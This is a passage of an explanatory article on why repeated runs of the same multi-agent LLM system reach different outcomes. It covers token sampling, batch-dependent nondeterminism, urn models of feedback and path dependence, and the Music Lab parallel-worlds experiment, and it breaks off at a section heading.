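# Why repeated runs of the same multi-agent system diverge, and how to evaluate such systems

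## Repeated runs and the chance events that separate them

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a shared task or operate in a shared environment, and see some of what the others do. In most current systems, each agent is a language model (a program that writes text piece by piece) with instructions, a memory, and tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Two runs of the same system on the same task often have different outcomes.

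The *configuration* is everything the experimenter fixes before the start: the models, the prompts, the task, the rules of interaction and the number of agents. A *run* is one history of the system from start to end. *Replicate runs* are runs of the same configuration that cannot influence one another. Chance covers everything the experimenter does not fix, including things few people think of as random, such as how busy a server is.

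Suppose five agents choose in turn between options A and B, and neither option is better. The first agent picks at random. Each later agent sees the tally so far and picks the leading option with probability three quarters, or tosses a coin if the tally is level. One run might go A, A, B, A, A, while a replicate with the same configuration goes B, B, B, A, B and ends with the opposite majority. The first agent's choice is an *early anchor*, meaning a choice near the start of a run, made partly by chance, that later agents see and respond to. *Feedback* is the process by which past choices change the probability of later ones. In this example, the first agent's option ends with the majority in 85 percent of runs, compared with 69 percent if every agent ignored the tally and tossed a coin. All five agents agree in 32 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent without the tally.

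*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates social networks in which each language-model agent sees a post and the number of its contacts who have already shared it, then chooses whether to share it too. Despite the feedback between agents, measuring how a single agent responded to different numbers of sharing contacts was enough to predict whether a post would spread through the whole network. Predictions that left out the number of sharing contacts failed.

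### Where chance enters

The most familiar source of divergence is the random sampling of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and a sampling procedure draws one token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. Scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent, so the agent looks up the order in roughly two runs out of three and escalates the case in one out of five. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread across the tokens. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the top action to 87 percent, and at temperature 0 the procedure always takes the highest-scoring token.

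A different token may only change the wording of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent it can change a command to a tool. The tool's reply then enters the next prompt, and the two runs work from different information. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared 1,140 records of six models on 19 tasks and found that most of the variation lay in the details of the commands. Repeated runs mostly used the same tools in the same order (an average agreement score of 0.87) but agreed less on the inputs they gave those tools (0.69).

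A run that uses sampling can still be repeatable, because the draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which is a deterministic algorithm. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the same seed, model, prompt and numerical conditions produce the same tokens. The numerical conditions are harder to hold fixed than the seed.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same text

Hosted models do not always return the same text for the same prompt, even at temperature 0, where they don't sample tokens at random. The fullest explanation is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025.

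1. Computers store most numbers with a limited count of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition matters. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.
2. A model's token scores come from very long sums. A graphics chip spreads this work over many cores. When many requests arrive together, each core can handle whole sums by itself. When few arrive, it is faster to split one sum over several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order of addition.
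3. A server processes the requests that arrive together as one batch. The size of the batch therefore affects the last digits of every score in it.
4. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which no single user can see or control.
5. If two tokens nearly tie for the highest score, a change in the last digits can reverse their order. The model then writes a different token, that token becomes part of the input for the next step, and the texts can separate from there.

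*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such reversal. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another answer to the same question, it gave "know" 46.64 percent and "have" 46.65 percent.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at token 103, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 runs produced at most 8 of the texts, so at least 72 came from the other 992 runs, which diverged from one another at later near-ties.

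Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines object that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gives identical bits each time, and that the computation behind a model's output is deterministic for a given batch. Their test supports this objection, since all 1,000 texts were identical once they replaced the routines with ones that add in the same order at every batch size.

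The effect on a score depends on the test. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Across the twelve, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points on a set of competition mathematics problems and about 1 point on MATH500, a larger set. Using 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones reduced these standard deviations to zero and 0.1 points, respectively.

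Exact repetition is now possible, but it is slower. The original deterministic set-up took 42 seconds, after some tuning, for work that the standard software did in 26. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes, but Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Vosti* that these work only for some models and settings. vLLM's mode reproduced every score exactly with one Llama model but failed in every kind of test with a Gemma model. Their own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch, which adds 5 to 7 percent to response time, whereas vLLM's deterministic mode more than doubles it. Experimenters can use these remedies if they run the model themselves, but if they rent it from a provider they usually cannot control how their requests are batched.

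### Message order and outside tools

Multi-agent runs can also diverge because of message order, which is not a factor in a single model call. When agents work at the same time and post results as they finish, network delays and server load help determine whose message comes first, so the order can change by chance between runs. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) set the speaking order deliberately to measure its effect. Two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model debated multiple-choice questions for four rounds at temperature 0, and the majority decided the answer. On questions where the two sides disagreed beforehand and the group adopted one side's answer, the stronger model prevailed in 79.8 percent of cases when it spoke first and 58.8 percent when it spoke last. Overall accuracy fell much less, from 68.8 to 66.4 percent.

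Timing also makes runs hard to compare. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests main agents that keep working while helper agents report back. It uses a controller that holds each report until set conditions are met, because natural arrival times are hard to reproduce. All nine main agents succeeded less often when reports arrived one by one than when they arrived together, with average success rates of 26.0 and 29.7 percent.

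Tools can also change between runs. Live websites change outside the experimenter's control, which is why *TimeWarp* (2026) avoids testing web agents on them. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) kept the model and the prompt fixed while enlarging the collection of documents that the system could search. Answers from before and after the enlargement differed in meaning 21.1 percent of the time. But two answers from the same version of the collection differed 10.9 percent of the time, so about half of the apparent effect was ordinary variation between repeats. The share of correct answers fell by only 1.5 percentage points, because newly correct answers largely offset newly incorrect ones.

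Scoring a finished run adds its own noise, so identical runs can receive different scores. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a language model judged the same fixed records three times, and success rates had a standard deviation of 0.95 points for one agent and 0.79 for another. Complete reruns of agents in the same study, on GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6, gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points.

### One agent, ten runs

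Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest measurement of this variation for single agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check whether the agent's repair works. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the benchmark, which produced 60,000 trajectories, each the full record of one attempt at one problem.

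Most papers report the score of a single run. When six pairs of model and scaffold were each run ten times, the gap between the lowest and highest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the pair, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. A reported improvement of two or three points can therefore be due to chance. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread for any of the six pairs, and for one of them it lowered the average score from 31.4 to 20.4 percent.

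The trajectories first differed within about the first 1 percent of their length. For the model DeepSWE-preview on the simpler scaffold, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues follow one pair of runs at temperature 0 that matched for 93 tokens. At token 94, one run went on to search for a particular class in the code and the other to look through the source code. The first run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

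An early first difference suggests but does not prove that early tokens determined the outcome. Two runs can phrase their opening thoughts differently at token 5 and still make the same repair, and the worked case is a single pair. Measuring how much the early difference affected the outcome would require restarting many runs from just before it and just after it and comparing the results.

### Noise that averages out and noise that feedback enlarges

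The same data show why a single-agent score is fairly stable even though individual attempts are not. DeepSWE-preview on its own training scaffold solved 34.4 percent of problems on average. With five attempts per problem, it solved 52.9 percent at least once and 15.5 percent every time, so it had both successes and failures on about 37 percent. Yet the total score had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, because an unlucky token in one problem has no effect on the other 499. If the problems are independent, the standard deviation for an average score of 34.4 percent can be at most 2.1 points.

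A run that ends in one decision has no such averaging. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents repeatedly analyse identical financial data and give a yes-or-no conclusion. Two runs of the same model reached different conclusions 12 to 20 percent of the time, depending on which of three leading models the agents used.

Many multi-agent systems also end in one collective outcome. Adding agents makes that outcome more stable across runs if the agents act independently, but may not if they respond to one another. If 1,000 agents independently choose A or B with equal probability, the standard deviation of A's share across runs is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, and A's share ends between 47 and 53 percent in about 95 percent of runs. With a million agents, the standard deviation would be 0.05 percentage points.

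If every agent copies the first, A's share is either 0 or 100 percent, and the standard deviation is 50 points however many agents there are. If the 1,000 agents instead form ten groups of 100 and each group copies its own first member, the standard deviation is 15.8 points, the same as for ten independent agents. In all three cases, an agent that hasn't seen any other agent's choice picks A half the time, so testing single agents cannot distinguish these systems.

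Feedback can also make runs more alike than those of independent agents. This happens when agents prefer the less crowded option and so push the share back towards one half. Experiments are needed to show which kind of feedback prevails among language models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) examines whether copying leads them away from what they would choose alone. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) describes committees of five agents whose runs diverge after a slight change to the starting prompt, even in a fully deterministic set-up.

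How much an evaluator can learn from one run depends on how much of the difference between runs comes from the early anchors. If they account for most of it, a run with 1,000 agents may provide little more information than a single coin toss, and only replicate runs can show what else the same configuration produces. If later choices correct a misleading start, one long run may come close to the typical result. Which of these happens depends on how strongly the current shares influence each new choice, and urn models describe that influence in its simplest mathematical form.

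## Urn models: how early draws decide a final share

An urn model represents a sequence of agents' choices by adding a coloured ball to an urn for each choice. The colours already in the urn affect the colour of the next ball. The best-known version, named after the mathematician George Pólya, dates from 1923. The urn starts with s balls, some of colour A and some of colour B. At each step someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another ball of the same colour.

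Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour, so s = 2. The first draw gives A or B with probability 1/2 each. If it gives A, the urn then holds two A balls and one B, so the next draw gives A with probability 2/3. Two A's in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and so do two B's, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After three draws, the four possible tallies (0, 1, 2 or 3 A's) have probability 1/4 each. In general, after n draws, every tally from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1).

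Within a single run, A's share moves less and less, because each new ball is a smaller part of the total. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the classical result that the share converges, with probability 1, to a random value. If the urn starts with *a* balls of colour A and *b* of colour B, that value has a Beta distribution, whose density at *x* is proportional to *x*^(*a*−1) × (1−*x*)^(*b*−1). Starting with one ball of each colour, the density is flat, so a run is as likely to settle near 3 percent as near 50 or 97.

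The urn gives a rule for how agents choose. After n choices the urn holds s + n balls, so the next draw picks one of the s original balls with probability s/(s + n). Otherwise it picks a ball that an earlier agent added, which amounts to copying a randomly selected predecessor. The original balls therefore represent what agents would choose by themselves. The *independent baseline* is the same agents doing the same task with no information about what others chose, and an option's *intrinsic appeal* is its share of choices in that baseline. In the urn, A's intrinsic appeal is its share of the original balls. An agent's own preference counts as much as s choices by other agents. With s = 20, the 21st agent has 20 predecessors and is equally likely to copy one of them or follow its own preference.

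Averaged over many runs, A's final share equals its intrinsic appeal, but in a single run the less appealing option can finish ahead. If the urn starts with two A balls and one B, A ends with less than half of the choices in 25 percent of runs. If it starts with twenty A's and ten B's, the proportions are the same but there are ten times as many balls, and A ends with less than half in only 3 percent of runs.

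### How much the first n draws decide

Early draws account for part of the variance in the final share between runs. To calculate the exact fraction, let m be A's share of the starting balls and x its share at some later point, when the urn holds N balls.

1. The next draw raises the share by (1 − x)/(N + 1) with probability x, and lowers it by x/(N + 1) with probability 1 − x. The average change is zero, and the variance of the change is x(1 − x)/(N + 1)².
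2. Each draw therefore multiplies the average of x(1 − x) over all runs by 1 − 1/(N + 1)², which equals N(N + 2)/(N + 1)².
3. Multiplying these factors from N = s up to N = s + n − 1 cancels nearly everything. After n draws the average of x(1 − x) is m(1 − m) × s(s + n + 1) / [(s + 1)(s + n)].
4. The variance of the share between runs is m(1 − m) minus this average, which comes to m(1 − m)/(s + 1) × n/(n + s). As n grows without limit, the last factor goes to 1 and leaves m(1 − m)/(s + 1), the eventual variance.

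So the first n draws account for a fraction n/(n + s) of the eventual variance between runs. A straight line fitted to the final shares of many runs against their shares after n draws would explain this fraction of the variance. It is also the probability that the next agent copies.

| Starting balls (s) | Variance decided by the first 30 draws | Standard deviation of the final share, even start | Range that holds the middle 95% of runs |
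|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 0.29 | 0.03 to 0.97 |
| 20 | 60% | 0.11 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| 200 | 13% | 0.035 | 0.43 to 0.57 |

The first s draws determine half of the variance in the final share, and the first 9s determine 90 percent. With s = 2, the first draw determines a third. Choosing A instead of B at draw k changes the expected final share by 1/(s + k), so later choices matter less. With s = 2, that change is 33 percentage points for the first agent, 8 for the tenth and 1 for the hundredth. With s = 200, it is half a percentage point for the first agent.

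After 30 draws, the typical error in predicting the final share is 0.07 for both s = 2 and s = 20, so a high percentage in the second column does not mean that the outcome is nearly certain by then. Final shares vary more between runs at s = 2, and most of that extra spread arises within the first 30 draws.

The eventual variance does not depend on the number of agents. With s = 20, the final share has a standard deviation of about 0.11 across runs, whether each run has ten thousand agents or ten million. That is roughly the same spread as for groups of 21 agents who choose independently. Adding agents makes each run settle more precisely on its own value but does not bring the runs closer together.

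### Why one record can look like independent choices

Suppose an evaluator has the full record of one run in which 800 of 1,000 agents chose A. If the choices were independent, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the agents' preference for A would be 77.5 to 82.5 percent. But if the choices came from a Pólya urn that started with one ball of each colour, the agents would have no preference, and a second run would be as likely to end with a minority choosing A as with a majority.

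No test on the sequence of choices from a single run can show whether the agents copied each other or chose independently with the same fixed preference. In Pólya's urn, the probability of a sequence depends only on how many A's and B's it contains. Starting from one ball of each colour, for example, the sequences AAB, ABA and BAA each have probability 1/12. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, the urn is therefore statistically identical to a process in which a number X is drawn once from the Beta distribution and every agent then independently chooses A with probability X. Because X stays fixed throughout a run, a single run of the urn looks exactly like a run of independent agents with a fixed preference.

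Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1985) proved in *Exchangeable Urn Processes* that Pólya's urn is the only urn in the broad class they studied with this property, apart from urns whose draws are independent or all the same. With other kinds of feedback, the order of the choices does carry some information about the copying.

Replicate runs alone are not enough to establish that early choices caused the variation in outcomes. The runs may have differed from the start, for instance because a provider changed the model between them. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, analyses such cases as urns whose rule is random but stays fixed throughout a run, and separates the variance between systems from the variance within each one. An experimenter can distinguish the two explanations by forcing the first choice. In the urn with one ball of each colour, forcing the first draw to be A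 raises the average final share of A to two thirds, and forcing B lowers it to one third. If a hidden difference between runs produces the spread and agents ignore one another, forcing the first choice has no effect on later ones.

### Urn functions and stable shares

In Pólya's urn, the probability that the next choice is A equals A's current share. Real agents may respond to popularity more strongly or more weakly than that. The *urn function* f(x) gives the probability that the next choice is A when A's current share is x. Independent agents have a flat urn function, since the share does not affect them. Pólya's urn function is the diagonal f(x) = x.

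After n choices, the next one changes A's share x by (f(x) − x)/(n + 1) on average. The share tends to rise where f lies above the diagonal and fall where it lies below. Dividing by n + 1 means each choice moves the share less as the run grows.

Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980), in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, proved that for a continuous f the share converges, with probability 1, to a point where f(x) = x, which is where f meets the diagonal. If f crosses the diagonal from above to below as x increases, the crossing is stable, and a share slightly to either side tends to move back toward it. If f crosses from below to above, the crossing is unstable, and small deviations grow. If f stays strictly between 0 and 1, a run has a positive probability of ending at any crossing where the slope of f is below 1, and zero probability of ending where the slope is above 1. Runs don't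 end at unstable crossings because, as Pemantle explains, random variation in individual choices moves the share off the crossing, and the feedback can then carry it further away.

The crossings therefore show how many long-run outcomes one configuration can have. With a single stable crossing, all runs eventually settle at the same share. If there are several, early random fluctuations determine which one a run reaches (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987, *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*). Pólya's urn function lies on the diagonal everywhere, so a run can settle at any share.

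One family of urn functions contains all three situations. Suppose the probability of choosing A is proportional to its share raised to a power α, so that f(x) = x^α / (x^α + (1 − x)^α). At α = 1 this is Pólya's urn. At α = 2, an option with 60 percent of past choices has a 69 percent chance of being chosen next, and every run ends with one option's share approaching 100 percent. At α = 0.5 that chance is only 55 percent, and every run approaches an even split. In all three cases agents are more likely to choose an option when it is more popular. Whether runs diverge depends on how steeply that probability rises with the option's share, so knowing that agents copy one another is not enough to predict it.

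The earlier example of five agents fits the same scheme, with an urn function of 0.25 below one half and 0.75 above it. If the run continued forever, A's share would settle at 25 or 75 percent. The first agent's option would hold the final majority in 83 percent of such runs, almost as often as with five agents. An initial lead of one has a two-thirds chance of never disappearing. In the remaining third of runs, the tally returns to a tie and both options again have equal chances, so the first agent's option wins with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

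### Following the majority of three earlier choices

Agents often see a sample of earlier choices rather than the whole tally. In *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics*, Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1994) study buyers who choose between two equally good technologies after asking an odd number of existing users which one they use. Each buyer follows the majority of the sample with probability p and chooses the other technology with probability 1 − p.

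With a sample of three, the majority favours A if all three users chose A, which has probability x³, or if exactly two did, which has probability 3x²(1 − x). The sum is 3x² − 2x³, and the urn function is

f(x) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)(3x² − 2x³).

An even split is always a crossing, because the two options are equally good. To test its stability, write x = 1/2 + d, where d is the deviation from an even split. The urn function becomes 1/2 + (2p − 1)(1.5d − 2d³), and its slope at d = 0 is 1.5(2p − 1). This slope exceeds 1 when p is greater than 5/6. Beyond that point the even split is unstable, and two stable shares appear on either side of it, at

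x = ½ [1 ± √((6p − 5)/(2p − 1))].

When agents conform with probability p = 0.9, option A's long-run share is either 14.6 or 85.4 percent. If A has 60 percent of past choices, the next newcomer chooses it with probability 61.8 percent, so its share tends to grow. If A has 95 percent, the probability is 89.4 percent, so its share tends to fall. When p = 0.8, the system has only one long-run outcome. If A has 60 percent of past choices, the next newcomer chooses it with probability 58.9 percent, so its lead tends to shrink.

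The minority option never disappears when p is below 1, since some newcomers always go against their sample. Dosi and colleagues conclude that imperfect information can preserve variety in a market. By their general formula, the threshold falls as samples get larger, from 83 percent for samples of three to 77 percent for five and 70 percent for nine. If each agent asks only one predecessor, an even split remains stable at every p below 1. Showing agents more of the record can therefore create two outcomes where there was one, even if the agents are no more willing to follow a majority.

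Two runs with the same current share can differ greatly in how likely they are to keep their current leader. If A has 60 percent after ten choices, it leads six to four, and a few contrary choices can reverse that. After 10,000 choices, the same percentage is a lead of 2,000. Franchini therefore treats the current share and the amount of remaining growth as separate quantities. Once a run has many choices, every share above one half is in the *basin of attraction* of 0.854, the set of shares from which the run ends at 0.854. Early in a run, chance can still move the share across one half.

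Even an established lead grows slowly. By Franchini's equation for the average path, when p = 0.9, the total number of choices must grow nearly 5,000-fold for the leading option's share to rise from 60 to 80 percent. The stable shares describe extremely long runs, so an experiment with a few hundred agents may stop far from either of them.

### Arthur's competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur used the same kind of mathematics to argue that accidents can decide which technology an economy adopts. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) considers technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a condition economists call increasing returns. Arthur had already set out the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983).

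Two types of buyer, in equal numbers, arrive in random order. Type R prefers technology A, and type S prefers B. Each buyer chooses once, taking whichever technology is better for them at that moment. Every adoption makes a technology more attractive to later buyers. While the two technologies are close, R buyers take A and S buyers take B, so A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability. If A gets far enough ahead, its added appeal outweighs the S buyers' preference for B, and every buyer from then on takes A. If B gets far enough ahead first, every later buyer takes B.

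This is *lock-in*, a state that feedback keeps in place once a run reaches it. Suppose each type of buyer gives up its natural preference when the other technology leads by 10. The lead then takes 100 purchases on average to reach 10 in either direction, and each technology wins half of the runs. No later purchase affects the result, however many there are. If the S buyers switched only when A led by 20, while the R buyers still switched when B led by 10, A would win only a third of the runs.

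The order in which buyers arrive matters here, as well as how many of each type arrive. Suppose both types switch when the other technology leads by two. If two R buyers arrive before two S buyers, the S buyers find A two ahead and take it too, so A wins. If the same four people arrive in the order R, S, R, S, the technologies are level after the fourth purchase and either can still win. *Path dependence* means that the final outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on the configuration. In Pólya's urn, by contrast, the chances of each final share after four draws depend only on how many times each color has been drawn.

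Arthur compares this case with two others. In the first, popularity has no effect on the benefits, so R buyers always take A, S buyers always take B, and the shares approach one half in every run. In the second, technologies become less attractive with use, for example because the best dam sites are used first. Buyers then switch to whichever technology is behind, which keeps the lead within fixed limits, and the shares again approach one half. Small early events have a permanent effect only under increasing returns. A small subsidy to the losing technology still shifts some adoptions under diminishing returns, but under increasing returns it has no effect after lock-in, because the gap in benefits keeps widening.

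The working paper also describes a case with no randomness. All buyers are of one type, so the first buyer chooses the technology that is better at the outset. That choice improves the technology, and everyone else chooses it too. Every replicate run ends the same way. Yet the rejected technology might have improved faster and served buyers better if they had started with it. Replicate runs can therefore agree on an outcome that is not the best the agents could have reached.

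Arthur's historical examples include the QWERTY keyboard and the petrol engine's victory over steam cars, though he advises caution about engineers' claims for the losing designs. The model proves that a worse technology can win by chance, but not that this happened in a particular case. Nobody can rerun the car market from 1896, for example, to see how often steam wins. Multi-agent AI systems are easier to study in this respect because an experimenter can run the same configuration again.

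### Self-correction and its speed

*Self-correction* is the movement of a run back towards the independent baseline after a misleading start, and some urns always show it. In an urn that Bernard Friedman described in 1949, each draw adds α balls of the drawn colour and β of the other. Pemantle reports that if β is above zero and smaller than α, the share converges to one half in every run, whatever the starting balls. He notes that many people find this surprising, as it holds even when each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other.

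The simplest self-correcting rule for agents is linear, f(x) = a + bx, with b below 1. When b is between 0 and 1, the rule describes agents that each copy a randomly picked earlier choice with probability b and otherwise follow their own preference. The urn function crosses the diagonal only at a/(1 − b), the intrinsic appeal of A, so all runs end at this independent baseline. The weight of independent judgement stays at 1 − b, whereas in Pólya's urn it is s/(s + n) and falls towards zero as predecessors accumulate.

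After n choices, the next choice multiplies the share's expected deviation from its stable value by 1 − (1 − b)/(n + 1). Over many choices, the expected deviation shrinks as n^−(1−b), so halving it takes 2^(1/(1−b)) times as many choices. That is 4 times as many for b = 0.5 and 1,024 times as many for b = 0.9. With b = 0.9, a deviation present after 10 choices would be expected to halve by about 10,000 choices and fall to a quarter of its size by about 10 million.

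The table shows the consequences for agents with no preference between A and B. The first agent tosses a coin to choose, and each later agent copies a random predecessor with probability b and otherwise tosses a coin.

| Probability of copying (b) | Factor by which n must grow to halve an early deviation | Standard deviation between runs after 1,000 choices | After 1,000,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
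| 0 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.043 | 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

After 1,000 choices, runs with b = 0.9 are as far apart as the final shares of a Pólya urn that starts with two balls, which has no pull back toward one half. The theorem that all runs end at one half holds for both the second row and the last, but no realistic experiment would run long enough to get there in the last row. Friedman's urn with 1,000 balls against one converges even more slowly. It behaves like a linear rule with b = 0.998, so halving a deviation requires multiplying the number of draws by a 151-digit number.

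The main source of differences between runs changes at b = 0.5. Every choice adds new noise, and the effect of this noise on the share shrinks as 1/√n. If b is below 0.5, early deviations shrink faster than that, and the remaining differences between runs come mostly from noise spread over the whole history. If b is above 0.5, early deviations still vanish eventually, but more slowly than the noise, so they account for most of the differences between runs. Pemantle gives the corresponding theorem for Friedman's urn, in which early fluctuations persist when (α − β)/(α + β) is above 0.5.

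The same arithmetic makes the threshold in the majority-of-three rule hard to see in short runs. Near any stable crossing, the slope of the urn function acts as b. For p = 0.8, the even split is the only stable share, but the slope there is 0.9, so the number of choices must grow about a thousandfold before a small early lead halves. For p = 0.9, the even split is unstable, and the number of choices must grow at least 32-fold before a small lead doubles. In a run of a few hundred agents, the lead barely changes on average in either system, so their difference in long-run behaviour is a poor guide to what an experimenter will observe.

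It is also hard to measure a slope accurately enough to predict the long run. An experimenter can show an agent different shares and record how often it picks A. With a displayed share of 60 percent, a slope of 0.9 at the even split implies that the agent picks A 59 percent of the time, whereas a slope of 1 implies 60 percent. About 10,000 answers are needed for this gap to equal two standard errors. More extreme displayed shares produce larger gaps, but the estimate then assumes that the response is a straight line. Franchini shows that the path of a single long run also contains information about the urn function, but only at the shares the run passes through. A run that has settled provides one point on the curve and does not show whether other stable shares exist.

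### What the models leave out

All the urn functions above assume that the probability of the next choice depends on the past only through the current share. They also assume that A and B stay the same, that each agent chooses once, and that every agent can see the whole record. Multi-agent AI systems often violate these assumptions, which can strengthen or weaken the influence of early accidents.

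The options may change as agents work. When agents edit a shared plan or program, later agents choose between versions that contain earlier agents' work. In Arthur's model, adoption similarly improves a technology, and he notes that the result depends on how long the improvement continues. If the benefits level off, the two technologies can share the market. A team of agents may likewise repair the faults of an early plan until it is as good as the alternative, or build so much on it that changing course would take too much work.

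Agents usually have limited memory, because a language model can read only so much text at once, and they may lose access to the first choices. Runs can still diverge when this happens. Pemantle describes an urn, originally a model of American primary elections, in which later draws can add more balls than earlier ones. If the balls added at each draw always make up at least a fixed fraction of the urn, old choices lose their weight, and the share of a given color ends at 0 or 100 percent in every run.

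Agents in conversation exchange reasons as well as votes. A single correct argument can overturn a large majority, and so can a persuasive error, so two runs with the same tally may have different likely outcomes. No function of the share alone can represent this difference. In the debates between stronger and weaker models, for example, speaking order affected the result.

In a network, each agent sees only its own contacts, so different groups of agents in the same run can settle on different options. A total share of one half may then come from two groups that each agree internally. Response curves can still be useful in networks, and they have helped predict how posts spread in simulated social networks.

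An experimenter can measure how far runs diverge without knowing the urn function. Several groups face the same options at the same time, without seeing one another, and the experimenter compares their final shares. Each replicate run is called a *world*. Sociologists ran such experiments with thousands of human participants well before anyone tried them with language models.

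## The Music Lab experiment: one song market in parallel worlds

The best-known experiment of this kind used Music Lab, a website where visitors could play and download songs by unknown bands. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, wanted to explain why hit songs, books and films are many times more successful than the average, even though experts routinely fail to predict them. Hits might simply be much better than everything else, but then experts should be able to recognise them. Alternatively, people might pay attention to what others have chosen, so that small chance leads grow. A real market has only one history, which fits either explanation, so the researchers ran the same market many times at once, in two experiments with 14,341 participants.

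### Nine copies of one website

Each visitor filled in a short survey and then saw a menu of 48 songs. Clicking a title played the song. The visitor rated it from one to five stars, could download it for free, and went back to the menu to play another or leave.

In each experiment, the site assigned visitors at random to nine worlds. One in five entered the independent world, where the menu showed only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went in equal numbers to eight influence worlds, where the menu also showed how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and the site did not tell participants that other worlds existed. The independent world is the independent baseline. A song's intrinsic appeal is its share of the downloads there, which is not necessarily the same as its musical quality.

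The researchers needed songs that participants did not already know, so they drew about 200 bands at random from a music-hosting site and dropped those that toured widely or had many page visits. Of the rest, 51 agreed to take part, and the experiment used 48 songs, the most that would fit legibly on a screen. Two experts in popular music recognised none of them. Participants claimed to have heard of a band the researchers had invented slightly more often than they claimed to have heard of two real bands left out of the experiment.

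Because the experiment ran on a website, Salganik and colleagues could not stop participants in different worlds from talking to one another. They discarded the data of anyone who had heard about a particular song or band from a friend. They also ignored whatever a participant did after logging off or after two hours, and used browser cookies to send returning visitors back to their original world. Any remaining influence between worlds would have made them more alike, so the researchers regard the differences they measured as a lower bound.

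The two experiments differed in how the menu presented the songs. In experiment 1, the site showed them in a grid of 16 rows and three columns and shuffled the order for each participant, so a popular song had a higher download count beside it but no better position on the screen. In experiment 2, the site listed the songs in a single column. It sorted them by downloads in the influence worlds, with the most popular at the top, and put them in random order in the independent world. Sorting adds a second kind of feedback, because people tend to click near the top of a list even if they ignore the download counts, and the resulting downloads help keep the top songs there.

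### Market share, the Gini coefficient and U

A song's *market share* is its downloads divided by all downloads in the same world. With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1 percent.

The *Gini coefficient* (G) measures how unequal the shares are within one world. It is the sum of the absolute differences in share over all ordered pairs of songs, divided by twice the number of songs. It is 0 if all songs have equal shares and 0.98 if one of 48 songs has every download.

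*Unpredictability* (U) measures how much the songs' shares differ between worlds. A song's unpredictability is the absolute difference in its share between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds. U is the mean of this value over all songs. A made-up market with two songs and three worlds shows the calculation.

| World | Downloads of A | Downloads of B | Share of A | Share of B | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
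| 1 | 30 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 48 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

1. A's share differs by 0.1 between worlds 1 and 2, by 0.4 between worlds 1 and 3, and by 0.3 between worlds 2 and 3.
2. The average for A is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3)/3, or about 0.27.
3. B's share is always one minus A's, so its differences are the same and its average is also 0.27.
4. U is the mean over the two songs, 0.27.

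G and U can vary separately. If B had 80 percent of the downloads in all three worlds, G would be 0.3 in each and U would be zero.

### Why the independent world needed 1,000 splits

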